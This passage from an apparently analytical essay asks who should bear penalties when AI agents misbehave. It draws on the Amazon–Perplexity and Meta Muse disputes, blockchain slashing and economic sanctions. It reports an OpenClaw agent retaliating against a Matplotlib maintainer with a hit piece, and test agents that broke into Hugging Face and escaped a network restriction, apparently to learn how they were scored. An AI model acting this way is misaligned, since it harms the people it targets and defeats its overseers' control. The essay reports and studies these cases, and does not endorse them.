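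The Ninth Circuit then cancelled the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court held that, on the facts before it, it was the shopper who accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's tool. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other law, such as tort law.

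Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

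If Comet were blocked, Amazon shoppers could still place orders themselves. They would lose mostly time, and perhaps some protection from advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon's real complaint was that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its adverts. Amazon said in its lawsuit that Comet posed security risks. Perplexity would lose more than any one customer would, because an assistant that can't use Amazon is a less attractive product. According to Retail Insight Network, the appeals court thought an injunction would place an unnecessary burden on the company.

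Small losses can add up when an agent has many users. In September Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set Muse up by late October, and that more than a quarter of its users had shopped with it. If one million of them each lose ten minutes to the block and value their time at 30 dollars an hour, the total loss is 5 million dollars, though they did nothing to provoke it except choose an assistant that Amazon doesn't accept.

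Amazon probably wasn't penalising anybody when it blocked Muse. A refusal to deal can be a penalty, but Amazon had reasons to keep Muse out whether or not the block changed how Meta or anyone else behaved later. Amazon said that Muse appeared to enter its store without authorisation and to store customers' login details, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. It also has its own shopping assistant to promote, and it has an interest in protecting its income from adverts that people see on its site. A strict ban on penalties would therefore still allow most such blocks, even if they harmed shoppers as much as a penalty would.

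Perplexity's refusal to identify its Comet agent could also shift losses from the company to its users. Amazon alleged that it could not tell Comet's activity from a person's. A shop that can't tell them apart can't block the agent alone, so its surest measure is to suspend the account that the agent uses. The user can then no longer buy anything there, and may lose access to films or books they have already paid for. Requiring agents to identify themselves would let shops block an agent without suspending the user's account. It would also let shops exclude agents for purely commercial reasons, which helps explain why Perplexity would object.

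The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could have a similar effect. If the assistant is a tool used by the shopper, the shopper becomes the natural target when something goes wrong. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could accidentally face significant legal exposure if they had to check whether they were allowed to use every service they visit. Amazon has already argued that Muse's access would breach terms its customers agreed to. A fault-or-consent rule that accepted such terms at face value would protect very few shoppers, because most people don't read them.

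Threats did little to change Perplexity's conduct. According to Amazon's lawsuit, Perplexity ignored repeated requests to stop, and after the August ruling its spokesman said it would keep fighting for users' right to choose their own AI. Perplexity may have expected to win, in which case the threat of a court order would have had little effect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta is willing to tailor arrangements to individual businesses. But Meta already had such partnerships with other retailers, so this willingness may be unrelated to Amazon's block.

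### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In the third case, the agent retaliated. Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Willison (2026) writes that Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal because it clearly came from an AI. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

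Shambaugh told the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers, and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. The maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making in any case. Shambaugh believed the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code.

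All four versions of the ban would forbid what the agent did. Shambaugh had only refused to deal with it. He had taken nothing from it and broken no promise, so there was nothing to restore. He wasn't at fault, and he hadn't agreed to let contributors attack him in public. If he is right about the post's purpose, harming his reputation was the means of achieving it, so a ban based on intent would also cover the post.

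The post did Shambaugh some harm. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than his account. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that included made-up quotes from him, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. He argues that the attack took very little effort to produce, while checking every claim in it would take far more effort than most readers would make.

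He could do little to the agent in return. Closing its request blocked one contribution, and the agent had no money or career to lose. Nobody had claimed to own it, and he had no way to find the owner. GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, could have deleted the agent's account, but he asked the company not to because that would have removed the public record of what had happened. The agent's owner could also have opened another account, as with Ben's five-dollar replacement.

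The owner eventually came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the owner had set up the agent as a social experiment, running it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switching between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The owner claimed to have sent the agent mostly replies of five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional". Shambaugh says the owner kept it running for six days after the attack.

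A file describing the agent's personality included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. This is close to an instruction to retaliate, at least for an agent that takes a rejected contribution as bullying. The agent could edit the file, and its owner didn't know when the line about standing down had been added. If the agent wrote it, the disposition may have developed without anyone choosing it, much as Macé and colleagues fear training could produce vengefulness.

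Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. He based these estimates partly on writing style and the timing of the agent's activity, and nobody can verify the owner's account. If the owner did order the attack, they used an agent to do something they might not have risked under their own name.

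The owner had little to fear in either case. If someone would pay 50 dollars to run such an experiment for amusement, and had a 5 per cent chance of being identified, the penalty would have to be at least 1,000 dollars to deter them. A court could easily order that much, but Shambaugh would first have needed the owner's name. He had found a few clues to the owner's location but chose not to publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

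The agent did change its behaviour. It published an apology within 59 hours of its original code request and didn't attack anyone else, though its first post stayed online. It may have apologised because of public criticism, the owner's brief instruction or both. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and it is no longer active on GitHub. Only the owner could enforce these changes, so a fast way to reach the owner, perhaps through GitHub, would have helped Shambaugh more than any penalty he could have imposed on the agent.

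### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the agents' developer and their principal, so the consequences fell on a company that could supervise them. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a US senator opened an investigation. The self-imposed pause presumably hurt OpenAI's investors and any customers who had to wait longer for new products. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the test scored them. If METR is right, none of these losses would have mattered to them. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training, according to the Press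 Trust of India. The earlier pause may still have given OpenAI time to add safeguards, but those would make a break-in harder rather than make the agents expect to lose something.

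## Evidence from crypto staking and economic sanctions

Two practices that penalise the people a wrongdoer acts for have been documented for much longer than the disputes over OpenClaw and Comet. Some blockchains destroy part of the money that customers have placed with an operator who breaks the rules. For more than a century, governments have cut off trade with countries whose rulers they want to influence, and ordinary citizens have suffered much of the harm.

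### How a network penalises a validator's customers

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. In a proof-of-stake network, operators called validators lock up some of the network's currency as a stake, then propose and approve new blocks of entries. *STAKESURE* (2024) describes slashing as an economic penalty for provably breaking the network's rules. The usual example is double-signing, in which a validator approves two conflicting blocks at the same position in the ledger. A successful double-signing attack could let someone spend the same coins twice.

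The earliest staking networks did not require validators to lock up any money. According to *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run validators, this raised the "nothing at stake" problem, in which a validator does best by approving every competing version of the ledger. Later networks responded by requiring deposits. An AI agent that owns nothing poses a similar problem, and some people propose deposits for agents too.

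*STAKESURE* calculates how much slashing adds to the cost of bribing validators. If an attacker needs validators holding a third of the total stake, and the network destroys the stake of everyone who joins a failed attack, those validators risk a third of all the staked money, or 100 million dollars if 300 million is staked. But the calculation assumes that the network destroys each participating validator's whole stake and that the validator bears the loss.

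Neither is true of the Cosmos Hub, a network whose currency is the ATOM. Holders can delegate their coins to a validator and share in its earnings. Cosmos' *What are the risks associated with staking ATOM?* warns them that the network will destroy 5 per cent of their delegated coins if their validator double-signs, and 0.01 per cent if it signs fewer than 500 of the last 10,000 blocks. At the 4.36 million blocks a year listed in Valopers' *Parameters of Cosmos*, a validator would have to be offline for about 19 hours to incur the smaller penalty. Nobody receives the destroyed coins, so slashing is a penalty without restitution.

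Suppose a validator has 10,000 ATOM of its own and 990,000 from delegators. If it double-signs, the network destroys 50,000 ATOM, of which 500 belonged to the validator. The delegators, who are in Ben's position, lose the other 49,500, so the pass-through to them is 99 per cent.

The delegators' losses may do little to deter the validator, because Cosmos also expels validators that double-sign. If staking pays 10 per cent a year and this validator keeps 5 per cent of its delegators' earnings, expulsion costs it 4,950 ATOM a year in commission, far more than the 500 it loses directly. It would lose both amounts even if the network spared the delegators. Destroying the delegators' coins mainly gives people a reason to choose a careful validator, much as Levinson argues that collective sanctions encourage monitoring.

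How often delegators leave after a slash is uncertain. Researchers could count slashes and withdrawals, since the ledger records both, but the counts would be hard to interpret. An expelled validator stops earning anything for its delegators, so they have to move their coins whether or not they blame it. A slash for being offline costs someone with 1,000 ATOM only 0.1 ATOM, which they might not notice.

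Delegators who want their coins back must also wait 21 days, during which the network can still slash those coins for faults the validator committed before the delegators asked to withdraw. This avoids the problem that arises when an agent's owner can withdraw its deposit before most complaints arrive.

### Penalties for mistakes

Many of the validators that Cosmos slashes may not have been trying to cheat. Blockdaemon's *Cosmos Network Info*, from a company that runs validators, attributes double-signing to badly configured equipment or compromised keys. Cosmos developer documentation gives the example of a misconfigured security device that signs a series of old blocks. The network penalises only the first of these double-signings, because its designers expected many early faults would not be malicious.

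The penalty can still make operators more careful beforehand. For example, an operator might keep a backup server, and if both servers run at once with the same key, they can double-sign by accident. Since the penalty for double-signing is 500 times the penalty for being offline, an operator who isn't sure that the first server has stopped should wait before starting the second. Delegators can't make that decision, and few could check how an operator has set up its servers.

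On Tezos, another network, the penalty for approving conflicting blocks is small if one validator does it alone and larger if many do it together, according to *Canonical LST* (2026), a proposal for a Tezos staking token. This makes sense if isolated faults are usually mistakes and simultaneous ones are usually attacks. The rule would work less well for AI agents that run on the same model. If an update made a thousand copies of a selling agent misread their stock lists on the same morning, a marketplace with this rule would fine a thousand innocent owners at the highest rate.

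The token would spread losses across all its holders. If a million tokens represent a million coins and the network destroys 10,000 of those coins, each token is worth 0.99 coins instead of one. Each holder loses little and so has little reason to watch any particular validator. The proposal would instead remove slashed validators automatically and screen them before considering them again.

Harsh penalties can also drive away honest operators, just as mistaken fines can drive away honest sellers. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) argues that stricter slashing makes a network more secure if the set of validators stays the same, but also discourages new validators from joining, which makes the network less secure. The best penalty therefore depends on how strongly validators respond to the risk of being slashed.

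People who accept the risk of slashing in advance may still object when it happens. *Decentralization* reports that validators and delegators on Cosmos networks, including Chihuahua and Persistence, have often voted to reverse penalties for double-signing. Reversing a penalty may be fair if the fault was a mistake, but it makes later threats less credible. A marketplace that relied on sellers' consent to fines could face similar pressure to reverse them, especially if the sellers had a vote.

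### How often broad sanctions work

Economic sanctions restrict trade or finance to influence a foreign government or group. Broad sanctions restrict much of a country's economy, while targeted sanctions restrict particular people, organisations or goods, partly to spare civilians.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) has the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and splits some of them by target, goal or period to give 204 observations. It gives each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing the sanctions achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success, which requires at least a 3 on both. Sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent. The rate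 was 51 per cent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and 21 per cent for stopping minor military adventures.

Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, describes these as "tolerant standards". Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, and in eight he found no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. By his count, sanctions succeeded in about 4 per cent of cases.

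Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions helped, while Pape asks whether they worked by themselves. Pape's question is closer to the situation of Ana's agent, which can't use military force. But his figure can't be applied directly to AI agents either, because he studied ambitious political goals and left out commercial disputes.

The data also have problems. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, cautions that the dataset she helped compile relies on qualitative judgements about very different cases, and that its statistical models omit important factors. Most of the cases also concern governments that were already doing what the sanctions were meant to stop, so the dataset may leave out threats that kept a government from starting. Hufbauer and colleagues do mention a 2007 study by Petrescu, which found that sanctioning one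 party in a military conflict modestly deterred both that party and similar countries from entering new conflicts over the next five years.

In the dataset, sanctions succeeded against democracies 47 per cent of the time and against autocracies 28 per cent of the time, although statistical support for a real difference is modest. A threat to citizens should have more influence on a government that depends on them, just as a threat to Ben has more influence on an agent that serves him faithfully. An autocrat can instead shift the harm onto other people. Hufbauer and colleagues cite Manuel Noriega in Panama and Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, who controlled scarce goods and could sell them at very high prices. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) adds that governments under sanctions very often treat their citizens harshly, or more harshly than before.

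### Sanctions that aim to spare civilians

The United Nations moved towards targeted sanctions after its broad sanctions on Iraq caused severe hardship in the 1990s. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) reports on 63 episodes of targeted UN sanctions since 1991. Biersteker's research group judged them by three purposes: coercing a target into changing its behaviour, constraining what it could do, and signalling that it had broken an international norm. On average, the sanctions were effective 22 per cent of the time. *How and when do sanctions work?* (Biersteker and van Bergeijk) gives figures of 10 per cent for coercion and 27 per cent for constraining or signalling.

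One could object that signalling is too easy to achieve. Pape criticised another scholar's view that a sanction partly succeeds whenever it harms the target, because no sanction could then fail. That objection is weaker here, since a success rate of 27 per cent suggests that the group did not count every sanction as an effective signal. A more serious problem is that the UN rarely relied on its own sanctions alone. Regional organisations also had sanctions in place in 77 per cent of episodes, and someone used military force in 55 per cent, so it is hard to tell what the UN's measures achieved.

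Targeted sanctions also harmed people other than their targets. Biersteker reports humanitarian harm in 39 per cent of episodes, increased corruption and crime in 69 per cent, and stronger authoritarian rule in 54 per cent.

Targeted sanctions are also fairly easy to avoid. In 2006 the UN banned sales of luxury goods to North Korea, whose leader, Kim Jong-Il, liked Hennessy cognac and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Each country could decide what counted as a luxury, and Hufbauer and colleagues think Kim and his supporters probably still got what they wanted. They consider a freeze on North Korean money at Banco Delta Asia more effective. After the US Treasury named the bank as a money-laundering concern, it froze the deposits to protect its access to American financial markets.

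### Deaths associated with sanctions

Sanctions can do people far more harm than anything in Ben's case. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) estimates that unilateral sanctions caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 368,000 to 761,000. Unilateral sanctions here are those the United States or the European Union imposed without accompanying UN sanctions. The central estimate is 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and is similar to some estimates of the number of people killed by war, including civilians.

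The study compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, allowing for differences in income, schooling, democracy and war. Infant mortality rose by about 6 per cent in the first three years of economic sanctions and by more than 10 per cent after seven years. Infant mortality was not significantly higher just before sanctions began, which makes it less likely that governments imposed sanctions on countries where health was already getting worse. Sanctions can cause deaths by reducing government revenue for health care, limiting imports of medicine and food, and obstructing aid organisations.

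Even so, countries under sanctions may differ from others in ways the study didn't measure, so Rodríguez and colleagues also used the distance between countries' voting positions in the UN General Assembly to predict which countries would face unilateral sanctions. This method works only if those positions aren't related to health in some other way. For example, a government that often opposes the United States might also manage its economy badly. Most of the results remained significant when Rodríguez and colleagues controlled for trade and economic policy. The Center for Economic and Policy Research funded the study, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela.

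The study found no significant effect on mortality from UN sanctions, which in recent decades have mostly been targeted. This fits the idea that targeting saves lives. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect, and American sanctions may also do more damage because so many international payments are in dollars.

### Whether sparing bystanders weakens the penalty

Targeted sanctions appear to work less often than broad ones. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, puts the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and 20 per cent for most targeted ones. The table gives the results of the main counts.

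| Sanctions counted | Meaning of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues: all 204 observations | Goal at least partly achieved, with a contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues: limits on finance, exports and imports together | Same | 40% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues: limits on finance alone | Same | 36% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues: limits on trade alone | Same | 25% |
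| Pape: 115 cases from the earlier edition | Concession due to sanctions, not force | 4% |
| UN targeted sanctions | Change in the target's behaviour | 10% |
| UN targeted sanctions | Target constrained or norm signalled | 27% |

Successful sanctions also tend to cost the target more. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate an average loss of 3.3 per cent of national income when sanctions succeed, compared with 1.6 per cent when they fail. These averages exclude the UN sanctions on Iraq, whose costs were exceptionally high.

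This evidence doesn't prove that sanctions work better because they hurt bystanders, since governments choose different sanctions for different problems. About 60 per cent of the UN episodes were mainly about armed conflicts and about 14 per cent were about terrorism. Any sanction would be less likely to change the target's behaviour in these cases than in a dispute over a prisoner. The high success rate for limits on finance alone may have a similar explanation, because most of these cases involved cuts in aid, and the targets tended to be weaker and friendlier to the country imposing the sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk also argue that threats of sanctions work better than sanctions themselves, so records of imposed sanctions may miss many of the successes.

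Suppose a ruler cares as much about a dollar of his citizens' money as about one cent of his own. Sanctions that cost the public a billion dollars would influence him no more than freezing 10 million dollars in his own accounts. The freeze would do far less harm, but it would work only if someone found the accounts before he emptied them. Targeted sanctions may therefore fail because the target hides his money, rather than because they spare the public.

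Sanctions can target a ruler's personal accounts, but a loyal AI agent has none. Sparing bystanders may therefore weaken penalties more for such agents than for rulers, unless the agents have surrogate goals.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Ben has much more control over his agent than most citizens have over their government. He chose the agent, can read its logs, and can switch it off. People living under a dictatorship may have had no say in who governs them, and could be killed for protesting. Delegators are in between, because they choose a validator and can leave it, but have no say in how it runs its servers. Penalizing Ben is therefore more likely to improve supervision of his agent than sanctioning a country's citizens is to improve supervision of their government.

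Sanctions can also increase support for the government they are meant to weaken. Biersteker and van Bergeijk describe this "rally around the flag" effect in Russia. Ben might resent a fine he considers unfair, but it is unlikely to make him support the AI agent more.

The estimates of deaths from sanctions likewise have very little relevance to a 200-dollar fine. They would be more relevant if a hospital used an AI agent to buy medicine and suppliers responded to a broken contract by refusing to sell to it. The patients, like the citizens of a sanctioned country, would have had no part in choosing the agent and no way to switch it off.
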